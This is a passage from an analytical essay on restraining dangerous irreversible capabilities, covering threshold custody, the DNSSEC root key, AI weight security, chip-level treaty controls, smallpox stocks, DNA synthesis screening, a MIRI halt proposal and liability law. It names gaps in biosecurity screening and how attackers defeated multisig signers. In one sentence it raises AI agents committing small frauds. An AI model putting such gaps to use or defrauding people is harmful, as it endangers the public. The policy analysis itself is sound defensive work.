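For any formula of this kind, the secret, f(0), equals 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). The first three people can calculate it as 3 × 4 − 3 × 1 + 2 = 11. (If the answer falls outside the range 0 to 16, they add or subtract 17 until it fits.) Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. But the first two people alone can work out only that the secret is 9 + f(3). Since f(3) is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16, so is the secret, and they know no more about it than someone with no share. Real systems use enormous numbers so that nobody can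 try every possibility.

The method is vulnerable when the secret is created and when three people combine their shares. Whoever creates the secret, or sees it once the shares are combined, could copy it and later use it without the others.

Threshold signatures avoid this when the secret is a key for approving instructions. A digital signature is a number that only the key's holder can produce but anyone can check. In a threshold scheme, each person uses their share to produce part of a signature on one instruction, and enough parts combine into a valid signature. Nobody assembles the key in the process, so approving one instruction doesn't give anyone the power to approve another. The participants can also generate their shares jointly, so that nobody knows the whole key at any point.

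*Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) proposes instead producing a receipt that shows enough members approved a specific request. The number of approvals required could rise with the value of the transaction, so a group could require more for steps that are harder to undo. But the system that carries out the request must check the receipt, so anyone who can alter that system could bypass the quota.

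### Theft and lock-out

Requiring more of a fixed set of keys makes a thief less likely to get enough of them, but makes the group more likely to lose so many that it can't act. Suppose there are five keys, each with a 2% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being lost over some period, all independently. If k keys are required, a thief needs at least k, and the group is locked out if it loses more than 5 − k.

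| Shares needed | A thief gets enough | The group is locked out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | practically never |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | practically never | 22.6% |

Three of five is a good compromise if both failures are about equally bad. If nobody should use the capability for centuries, being locked out may do little harm, and a higher quota makes sense. If the group might need it in an emergency, being locked out could be a disaster. The group can often set separate quotas, requiring many keys to start something and only one to stop it.

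The table covers only theft and loss. Honest key holders can also approve a bad step by mistake, and three of five would do so 3.1% of the time when V = −1. That is about 400 times the risk of theft in the table, so the considerations for choosing a voting quota still apply.

Time makes both risks worse. If the 2% is an annual figure and nobody replaces the shares, a thief has a 4.6% chance of collecting three within ten years. If the group issues new shares every year and old ones don't work with new ones, the ten-year chance falls to 0.08%. Shamir's method makes this easy because the holders can add a new random formula whose value at zero is 0, which changes every share but not the secret. Even with annual replacement, a group using three of five would have a 69% chance of being locked out within a thousand years. Custody during a long reflection would need more shares or better ways of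 protecting them.

### The internet's root key

Joint custody already protects the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that these addresses are genuine, and the chain of signatures leads back to a single key for the "root zone" at the top of the system. IANA, which manages the key, has held public ceremonies for using it since 2010.

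According to Ondřej Filip, one of the officers who take part, the ceremonies take place four times a year, alternating between sites in Virginia and California. Each site has seven officers, all volunteers from the technical community, and at least three must be present at a ceremony. The equipment and credentials are in safes inside a secure room, and the organisers film everything. Seven more volunteers hold shares of a recovery key, and restoring a backup would require five of them. The group thus requires more people for the rarer and more dangerous operation.

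Kolkman (2017) explains in *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony* that an officer's duties include helping to open the deposit box containing the smart cards that operate the equipment. He calls the ceremonies "remarkably uneventful". Routine helps because people notice departures from it, and regular use reveals missing keys before an emergency.

The arrangement also allows both the share holders and the key to be replaced. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1* (2024) records a ceremony, broadcast live, that replaced two of the recovery share holders. The next day was reserved in case of problems. A year later the group was replacing the root key. An officer who attended in April 2025 wrote for LACNIC, the Latin American internet registry, that about 90% of the computers that look up addresses had accepted the new key. The officers also had to prepare to withdraw it if necessary.

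Lock-out has been a more visible problem than theft. In February 2020 a faulty safe lock delayed a ceremony by several days. Two months later the pandemic kept officers from travelling, so some sent their keys to IANA's staff and followed the ceremony remotely. This was a sensible way to keep the internet working, but it meant that one organisation temporarily held several keys.

### When the keys aren't independent

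A similar concession helped thieves take about $600 million in cryptocurrency from the Ronin network in 2022. Transfers needed signatures from five of nine keys. One company held four of the keys, and a partner had let the company sign for it during a busy period. Nobody withdrew the permission afterwards, so breaking into one company gave the thieves all five signatures.

Counting keys is therefore misleading if one party controls several of them. In the five-share example, if one office stores three of the shares and a burglar has a 2% chance of getting in, the risk of theft under a three-share quota is at least 2%, about 250 times the figure in the table. Raising the quota doesn't protect against a weakness that affects all five shares. If there is a 0.1% chance that a fault in common software exposes every share at once, the risk of theft is at least 0.1% even if the group requires all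 five.

Thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, even though different people held the keys needed to approve a transfer. The thieves had tampered with the software that displayed transactions, so the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer and actually signed away control of the funds. Each signer was meant to catch the others' mistakes, but they all saw the same false display. Adding more signers who used it would have made little difference.

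This is the same problem as with correlated advisers, so signers need separate sources of information as well as separate keys. Each signer could check a request on equipment from a different supplier, and at least one could confirm it directly with the requester.

### Custody of AI models

For AI, the thing to protect is usually a model's weights, the numbers the developer sets during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

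Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used a form of joint custody called two-party control since May 2025. An employee who wants access to the model weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time. The access then expires automatically. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which gives its staff more time to notice if someone is copying such large files.

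The security standard that includes these protections covers theft by criminals and ordinary employees. It excludes theft by governments that specifically target the company, and by insiders who have access to the weights or can request it. Two-party control makes theft harder for these insiders, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it would stop a determined one.

Both approvers also work for the same company, so they can't stop it from acting recklessly as a matter of policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers of AI able to automate research limit even their chief executives' ability to bypass the rules on internal use. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

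The companies that own the computers may in practice hold another key. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic promised to protect its weights from corporate spies at the cloud companies that host them, and probably can't. Anthropic's deputy head of security responded, but this didn't fully settle the matter for the essay's author. Either way, a list of approved key holders is incomplete if it omits people who can access the machines.

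More demanding arrangements are still only designs. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose requiring two people to approve critical operations and never leaving anyone alone in the most sensitive areas. Links between sites would use two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's device wouldn't expose everything. These measures are meant to withstand a state operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft aims to make this level of protection possible by 2028 or 2029, and notes that makers of commercial AI chips don't design them to resist physical attack.

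One way to close that gap would be a tamper-proof module that holds the weights. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what mattered most for AI security, and developing such a module came eighth (*AI Security Priorities*). This suggests that experts want one and that nobody has it yet.

### Chips that obey a quorum of states

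A lock held by one company or government would not reassure its rivals. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose AI chips with a built-in processor that enforces rules about what the chip may compute. The chip would accept new rules only if every state in a group, or at least k of its n members, had signed them, so no state could suddenly abandon the agreement by rewriting the rules on its own chips.

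Whether this supports restraint depends on what the chips do by default. If they run everything the rules don't forbid, and new rules need every state's signature, a single state can block a ban. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the most risk-tolerant state would then largely determine everyone's risk, as happens under the unilateralist's curse. If the chips instead refuse large computations until the states approve them, any state can stop a dangerous one. Aarne and Petrie think this stricter version might become acceptable after a major incident, with the states loosening the rules over time.

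A k-of-n rule would stop one state from vetoing everything, but major powers would probably insist on enough votes to block changes. With ten votes and a quota of seven, for example, a major power would want four. Without them, the other states could pass a rule that slowed down only its chips.

The proposal also needs a way to ensure that everyone installs new rules. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip without a current set would lock down. A state could then demand concessions by refusing to sign a replacement. Letting a majority extend the old rules would solve this. If one signature were enough to extend them, however, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones in its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could report which rules they are running, or that the signing devices could refuse to approve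 two conflicting sets.

Suspicious states would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor for the same chip, which would lock down if the two disagreed. Inspectors could also test one in every thousand finished chips. If a factory had tampered with 1,000 chips, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one of them. That might deter someone who needs thousands of chips to train a forbidden model. But stealing a finished model might take only one compromised chip, and the inspectors would have only a 0.1% chance of testing it.

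In the worst failure, a state that had secretly learned to bypass the rules could refuse to sign any changes, leaving its rivals bound while it raced ahead. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement under which states only verify one another's behaviour might be more stable, because the others could respond as soon as they discovered cheating.

No internationally trusted chip of this kind exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls such controls "technically feasible in principle but unevenly mature in practice". It also warns that they depend on the most advanced chips being made in only a few places, which may not remain the case.

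### A second copy

Joint custody restrains people only if they can't get the same capability elsewhere. If five nations require three keys to operate their only cooling system and one of them builds another, that nation can act alone again, even if it is outvoted, because the keys control only the first system.

The internet's root key is an unusually favourable case because computers around the world are set up to trust the official key. Anyone can generate another, but it would be almost useless. A second hydrogen bomb or mirror bacterium would work whether or not anyone recognised it. The *Progressive*'s staff could work out the secret of the hydrogen bomb for themselves, so they didn't need to steal it from any of the governments guarding it.

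AI models fall somewhere in between. Keys can protect one model's weights, but they don't stop a rival from training a similar model from scratch. Chips with built-in rules would hinder that rival only if it had to use them. Aarne and Petrie accept that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing ones without the rules. The other states might have time to respond, since building up a large stock of chips is slow, but they would have almost none if a model's weights were copied.

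## Reducing the number of actors who have the capability

Joint custody protects one copy of a capability. When many actors have their own copies, a group can try to reduce N, the number of actors able to take the step. Suppose ten of the twenty nations in the climate story, chosen at random, lose the means to cool the planet. If V = −1 and every nation follows the naive rule, the risk that at least one nation goes ahead falls from 96.8% to 82.2%.

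| Actors left, chosen at random | Somebody takes a step with V = −1 | Somebody takes a step with V = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96.8% | 36.9% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |

Removing half the actors does little to reduce the risk when many of them are tempted to take the step, because at least one willing actor probably remains. It nearly halves the risk when the step is so bad that few would take it.

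In practice, actors often choose whether to leave, and those who think the step is bad are the most likely to give up the capability. If the ten nations that leave are all sceptics, the risk stays at 96.8%, since they wouldn't have acted anyway. It stays there even if sceptics keep leaving until one nation remains, because that nation is the most optimistic of the original twenty. Bostrom and colleagues raised the same problem about letting only the capable actors vote.

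Sceptics still do some good by giving up the capability. A government that opposes cooling today may lose power to one that favours it, and if every nation with the capability reconsidered cooling a generation later, ten would again be safer than twenty. Having fewer owners also reduces the risk of accidents and theft, which can happen whatever the owner thinks of cooling.

Actors can give up a capability by destroying their stocks or by agreeing never to build it. They can keep it from others by controlling a scarce input or withholding knowledge.

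### Destroying stocks: smallpox

Seventy-five laboratories held the smallpox virus in 1975, but by 1984 only two did, one in Moscow and one in Atlanta (Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, 2022, *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*). Presumably none of the 75 wanted to release it, so the main danger was a leak or a theft. If each laboratory had a one in a thousand chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak in forty years would be 95% with 75 laboratories and 8% with two. It wouldn't matter much if the most careful laboratories gave up their samples first, as long as the careless ones did too.

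Getting from two holders of smallpox virus to none has proved harder. A World Health Organization (WHO) committee reported in 1986 that only five of some 60 virologists consulted in 21 countries wanted to keep the virus indefinitely. The committee later set a deadline of December 1993, then postponed it. WHO records that its member states decided in 1996 to destroy the stocks in June 1999, but it still describes their retention as temporary.

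Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov consider destruction pointless. In 2014 staff at the US National Institutes of Health found live smallpox virus that had lain forgotten in a refrigerator for more than 60 years, so nobody can be sure that the two official stocks are the only ones. The horsepox synthesis suggests that scientists could also make smallpox from scratch. (Both authors work at the Russian repository, which took over Moscow's stock in 1994, so they aren't disinterested.)

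*Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* accepts that scientists could recreate the smallpox virus but argues for destroying it anyway. Other states or terrorists might use the American and Russian stocks to justify weapons of their own, and once the stocks were gone, everyone would know that any new case was deliberate. The last claim is too strong, since a forgotten vial could also start an outbreak. But the excluded countries do resent the arrangement. Dawn reported that at the 2011 World Health Assembly, some 20 countries, including Iran, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, strongly opposed letting the United States and Russia keep the virus for longer.

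The preparations for destruction also weakened the case for it. The committee wanted to preserve information about the virus before destroying it, so it approved programmes to sequence the genome. Russian researchers completed the first sequence in 1992. Destroying the vials now would leave the capability with anyone who could recreate the virus from such a sequence.

### Controlling an input: synthetic DNA

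Biologists can order DNA from specialist companies or print it on a benchtop machine. Suppliers can screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms and check who is buying. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* describes how US screening policy began as voluntary guidance in 2010. Screening later became a condition of federal funding, until an executive order in 2025 left the rules uncertain.

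The White House issued a replacement DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. Federally funded life scientists will have to buy DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers, the non-profit security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers and report suspicious orders. New benchtop machines must refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

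The rules on buying synthetic DNA don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. This resembles the problem of sceptics leaving first, because the rules bind scientists who already answer to a funder, while someone trying to avoid scrutiny can buy elsewhere. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would have the Commerce Department regulate DNA synthesis more generally, and the House has its own bill. NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law covering every supplier, but neither has passed.

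Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) see other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT notes that orders shorter than 50 nucleotides escape screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about the benchtop machines already in use, which owners don't have to trade in, and about ways of altering a pathogen that need no synthetic DNA. The policy also applies only in the United States, although Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market.

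A buyer needs only one supplier to fill a dangerous DNA order. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, and each of them stops 90% of dangerous orders. A buyer who picks a supplier at random will get an order through 28% of the time, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen will succeed every time. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) therefore want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. They also want DNA to remain cheap and easy to buy for legitimate customers, who would otherwise bear most of the cost of screening.

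### Withholding knowledge: dangerous papers

In 2003, journals agreed to screen submissions for dangerous information, after the publication of papers on laboratory-made poliovirus and an altered mousepox virus. But authors need only one journal to accept their paper, as happened with the horsepox paper, just as buyers of DNA need only one company to fill their order. If ten journals each rejected a dangerous paper 90% of the time, and judged it independently, an author who tried them all would get it published 65% of the time. Journals could do better by sharing their reasons for rejecting a paper, but by the time a paper is submitted, the work is finished and its authors may have described it to colleagues or at conferences.

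Secrecy also fails when other people can make the same discovery, as they did in Rotblat's case. Withholding a result that many laboratories are about to reach gains little time and keeps it from people who could prepare defences. Secrecy makes more sense when the discovery was unusually hard to make or came from an accident that others are unlikely to repeat.

### Never building it

Actors may find it easier to forgo a capability they don't yet have, such as making mirror bacteria, than to surrender one.

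People generally credit the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons with keeping the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and still acquired the bomb, and North Korea left. The states that most wanted nuclear weapons were free to stay out. That record is a partial success if each additional nuclear state adds some danger, but it would be a failure if a single state could cause the whole disaster.

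Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, make this comparison in a draft treaty on AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They also cite the international ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology early. The precedent is weak, as they partly concede, because the ban covers using and transferring the weapons but not testing them.

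### Halting AI development

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development on demand. It distinguishes this from a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that lasts until developers have good reason to think they can proceed safely. Governments that disagree about whether to halt could still agree to build the switch.

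The agenda compares this plan with three alternatives. In a US National Project, the American government races to gain control of advanced AI. In a Light-Touch world, companies continue developing AI with little regulation. Under a Threat of Sabotage, states slow one another's AI projects by threatening to disrupt them.

| Scenario | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
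| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are MIRI's judgements, and MIRI favours a halt. But they illustrate that reducing N to one is very different from reducing it to zero. A successful national project would limit misuse by outsiders but leave everyone exposed to one government's mistakes and ambitions.

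The draft treaty shows what a halt might involve. It limits the computation used to train AI models, measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Other training above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
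| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Only in monitored facilities |

In a conference paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain that frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain, which inspectors can track. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, they would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 73 days to reach 10²³, so the chip limit gives much weaker protection against secretly improving an existing model.

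The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, developers could match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today with a training run too small to need approval. They argue that monitoring researchers is more feasible than it sounds, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

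A halt that only cautious actors joined would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries did. They therefore want a coalition that puts pressure on countries outside it, starting with export controls and sanctions.

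The treaty's decision rules are another difficulty. Either superpower's inspectors can refuse a training run, which favours restraint, but either superpower can also veto a permanent reduction in the limits. Such reductions would become necessary as algorithms improve. The treaty's technical head could lower a limit alone, but only for thirty days.

Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that a government could hide a project, or openly leave the treaty and use its existing chips before others could respond. Destroying the chips would lengthen the warning to perhaps a decade or more, but would also end many safe uses of AI. They accept that monitoring could help authoritarian governments, but think the present course is worse because it might leave the most powerful technology in the hands of one to ten people. They also wrote that neither superpower was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree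 to a halt, and that the plan would become less reliable if governments waited.

### When fewer actors is worse

Removing actors also removes people who might take a good step. In the model where good and bad steps are equally common, a group of naive actors does best with one or two members, and each member beyond that lowers the average result, but groups that use the best threshold improve with size. So reducing the number of actors makes most sense when they can't be trusted to allow for the curse, or when the capability is so dangerous that one mistake would outweigh many missed benefits.

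The few actors who keep the capability also gain power over everyone else. Joint custody of the remaining capability would limit that power only if the excluded actors shared control. Otherwise they may try to rebuild the capability they gave up. If two actors remain and a third, chosen at random, regains the capability, the risk that someone takes a step with V = −1 rises from 29% to 40%. But an actor who rebuilds the capability probably wants to use it, in which case the step is almost certain. Falling costs make rebuilding easier, so a group that reduces N has to keep checking that it stays reduced.

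### Noticing that removal has failed

Finding undeclared stocks requires searching old freezers and inventories, because inspecting known holders can't reveal them. A WHO (2026) team that visited the Atlanta smallpox repository in April and May found nothing that needed immediate correction, but it couldn't have found a forgotten vial somewhere else. An amnesty might encourage people to report any stocks they find.

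Controls on an input are easier to test. The US government plans to place test orders with DNA suppliers to see whether the suppliers catch them. Even if a random sample of fifty suppliers all passed, about 6% of suppliers could still be failing, and an attacker needs only one. Monrad and colleagues want 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030, which would be a great improvement but would still leave some suppliers that an attacker could use.

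For AI, Scher and colleagues suggest looking for missing chips and unexplained electricity use, and protecting whistleblowers. Inspectors could also watch for unfamiliar methods in permitted training runs, which might be a sign that someone had continued the banned research.

Rediscovered knowledge may leave no such trace. The *Progressive*'s staff wanted to publish how the hydrogen bomb works, so they revealed that they had figured it out, but someone who wanted to build one would have kept quiet.

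## Preventing defection beforehand or punishing it afterwards

A group that can't take a capability away from everyone can still try to stop people from using it, for example by requiring a licence, or it can leave the decision to them and make them pay for any harm they cause. Societies mostly deal with ordinary accidents by making people pay afterwards. A landowner can usually fell a tree without asking anyone, but has to pay for the repairs if it lands on a neighbour's roof.

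### Shavell's four factors

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares these two ways of controlling risk. He says which works better depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for all the harm, whether they would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

One argument for liability is that a laboratory usually knows more about its own experiment than a regulator does, and has a reason to use that knowledge if it expects to pay for accidents. But under the unilateralist's curse, the actor who goes ahead is the one with the highest estimate, which is probably too high, so a regulator can help even if it is no better informed than anyone else. If twenty naive actors need approval from a regulator whose independent estimate is as error-prone as theirs, the chance that a step with V = −1 goes ahead falls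 from 96.8% to 15.4%.

The limit on what people can pay is known as the judgment-proof problem. If the harm H is greater than the actor's wealth W, and q is the chance that a court holds the actor liable, then

expected penalty ÷ harm = q × W/H.

If a company has $1 billion in wealth and a 50% chance of being held liable for a $1 trillion harm, its expected penalty is $500 million, or 0.05% of the harm. The company therefore has a financial reason to spend no more than $500 on a precaution that prevents $1 million of expected harm. If the possible harm doubled to $2 trillion, the expected penalty would stay the same. An essay in Noema makes the same point about an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, so a worse disaster would cost it nothing more.

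An irreversible step may also be hard to trace to whoever took it. If a terrorist made a virus using a method published ten years earlier, the victims would struggle to prove which paper had helped. A lawsuit would be impossible if the step killed everyone.

Administrative cost depends on how many people a regulator has to watch. Courts deal only with cases where someone claims harm, while regulators also have to examine harmless activity. Checking twenty nations for aerosol aircraft would cost little compared with the possible damage, but checking every biology paper before publication would cost much more and delay much useful work.

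When a step could do enormous harm, the limit on what the responsible party can pay is usually reason enough not to rely on liability. Liability can still help, though. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), regulators make mistakes because they don't know enough about each risk, while liability is too weak because some people escape lawsuits or can't pay. Either regulation or liability can work better than the other, but using both is generally better than using just one.

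### How a penalty changes the action threshold

A penalty makes acting less attractive, so actors need a higher estimate of the action's value before they go ahead. In principle, a penalty of the right size could replace the caution that comes from considering the decisive case, but its effect depends on whether it applies to the act itself or only to harm.

In the model where good and bad steps are equally common, an actor whose estimate is x expects the step to be worth x/2. If everyone who acts pays a fixed penalty s, this actor goes ahead only if x/2 is greater than s. The action threshold is therefore

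T = 2s.

The best threshold for four actors is 1, so the right penalty is 0.5. (The penalty is in the same units as V, so 0.5 means that the actor minds paying it as much as a loss of 0.5 to the world.)

Damages are different because the actor pays only if V turns out to be negative. If the damages are d times the harm, the actor goes ahead only if

x/2 > d × E[max(−V, 0) | x],

where the last term is the average harm the actor expects, counting a good outcome as zero. When x is 1, this is only about 0.1. Damages would have to be five times the harm to raise the threshold to 1.

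| Actors | Best threshold | Fixed penalty that produces it | Damages that produce it, as a multiple of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 15 |
| 20 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 29 |

These figures assume that punishment is certain. If actors had a 50% chance of escaping it, both the penalty and the damages would have to double.

Damages equal to the harm would raise the threshold only to about 0.39. With twenty actors, somebody would still take a step with V = −1 about 82% of the time. Damages deter so little because the actor who most underestimates the harm also most underestimates the damages. A fixed penalty avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the actor's estimate of the harm.

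A fixed penalty can also deter too much. Actors who already account for the case in which their choice is decisive would become even more cautious, and the group would miss more beneficial actions.

### People whom penalties don't deter

Daniel Ellsberg expected to go to prison for leaking the Pentagon Papers and leaked them anyway. If someone thinks an action will save a million lives and considers life in prison no worse than one death, the threat of prison only slightly raises the benefit they must expect before acting. A harsher sentence would barely change this, because there is a limit to what a state can do to one person.

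A single actor who ignores a penalty can undo much of its benefit. With twenty actors and the best fixed penalty, somebody takes a step with V = −1 about 4% of the time. If one of the twenty ignores the penalty and follows the naive rule, the risk rises to 19%. If five do, it rises to 59%.

Other actors may expect the step to put them beyond punishment. A government might believe that an AI system would give it enough military power to ignore sanctions, and an attacker might not plan to survive. Even actors who could be punished may doubt that anyone will do it. Once a nation has taken an irreversible step, sanctions would cost the other nations money without undoing the harm, so those nations might prefer to accept the result.

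Making penalties harsher is also less effective than making them more certain. Doubling a sentence raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the chance of getting caught does. But the criminologist Daniel Nagin, in his review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), concluded that the chance of getting caught is the more effective deterrent, and found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences deters much crime. His evidence comes from ordinary crime, and a laboratory's managers, advised by lawyers, may weigh a sentence more carefully than a burglar does. Still, his conclusion favours spending on detection, which also allows inspectors to stop the step if they discover preparations early enough.

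### He Jiankui's edited embryos

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Many other laboratories had the tools to do the same. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit had said such work would be irresponsible without better evidence of safety and broad public agreement. His motives seem to have been mixed. He told the Associated Press that he felt a responsibility to set an example, while a Chinese court found that he had sought fame and profit.

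In December 2019 the court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. He had little warning of this, since the 2003 Chinese guidelines that prohibited what he did set no criminal penalty, and China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime only in 2021. He seems to have expected acclaim. His punishment is therefore weak evidence of whether a clear threat of prison would have stopped him.

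The sentence also couldn't reverse the edits, which the twins and a third child, born in 2019, may pass on to their own children. Several American scientists had known about his plans, but none warned the public. A duty to report such plans might have done more for the children than any punishment afterwards.

The punishment may have deterred others. In the five years after the sentence, no other scientist announced the birth of a baby from an edited embryo. But scientists also had other reasons to hold back. Experiments showed that editing could make embryos lose large pieces of chromosomes, and many countries already banned the use of edited embryos in pregnancy. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to make edited babies, Russia's health ministry called it premature.

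He returned to gene-editing research after leaving prison in 2022. In 2023 he told *The Guardian* that he had acted too quickly, but by 2024 he was saying he was proud of his work.

By 2025 American start-ups were raising money to develop embryo editing. One of them, Preventive, had about $30 million and said it would first investigate whether the technique could be made safe. US law stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of edited embryos intended for pregnancy, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked at working in the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium.

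He Jiankui's prison sentence in China evidently didn't deter investors in California from backing embryo editing. They could reasonably expect different treatment if they worked openly, improved the technique and chose a country that allowed it. People can avoid national bans in the same way, so the case favors prevention over punishment only if countries cooperate. The direct harm was also relatively limited, affecting three children and their possible descendants. If He had released a new virus instead, it could have killed many of the people his punishment was meant to deter.

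### The case for letting people act first

Sanctions let people act without waiting for permission and make better use of what people know. In the twenty-actor model, the best fixed penalty leaves a 4% chance that somebody takes a step with V = −1 and a 1% chance that nobody takes one with V = +1. The regulator with a single estimate approves the bad step about 15% of the time and blocks the good one about 16% of the time. The penalty is more accurate because all twenty actors judge the step and each acts only if their estimate is very high, but this works only if they all care about the penalty.

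In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes that courts charge companies for that risk before a catastrophe happens, by awarding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse.

Suppose a company's carelessness creates a one in a million chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $1 million. Liability for the catastrophe adds only $500 to the company's expected penalties, for the reasons above. But suppose the same carelessness has a 1% chance of causing a near miss. If the company had to pay $100 million in punitive damages for each near miss, which a company worth $1 billion could afford, its expected payment would be $1 million, equal to the expected harm.

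The method works less well as near misses become rarer. If the chance of a near miss were 1 in 10,000, the damages would have to be $10 billion, and the company would again be unable to pay. Weil accepts that liability is unlikely to be a sufficient deterrent against disasters that come without such warnings.

Companies might also remove the warnings without reducing the danger. A developer could, for example, stop its AI agents from committing small, visible frauds while doing nothing about their ability to help with a biological attack. Weil acknowledges this problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and wants punitive damages to depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. Courts would then have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and they might make large errors.

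According to the same essay, existing US law falls short because victims must prove negligence and because it greatly restricts punitive damages. Weil therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. He would also require insurance that increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice of one of his talks. Compulsory insurance is partly preventive, since a company that no insurer will cover can't legally proceed. But insurers have limited wealth too, so insurance alone only moves the judgment-proof problem to a richer company.

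Lawyers disagree about how large a role liability should play in governing AI. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think it should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce meaningful regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI adds that developers should ask what would make their systems safe, not how to satisfy a checklist. It responds to the worry about innovation by saying that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This answer is incomplete because a developer that pays for all the harm may receive only a small part of the benefit, and so might abandon a project that would have been good for the world.

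### The costs of blocking people

A stricter regulator approves fewer dangerous steps but blocks more good ones. If the regulator with a single estimate approves only steps that it values above 1, it approves a step with V = −1 about 2% of the time, but also blocks a step with V = +1 half the time. People seldom notice when a good step is blocked, because they can't see the vaccine or discovery they would have had. A regulator that expects blame only for disasters will therefore tend to be too strict.

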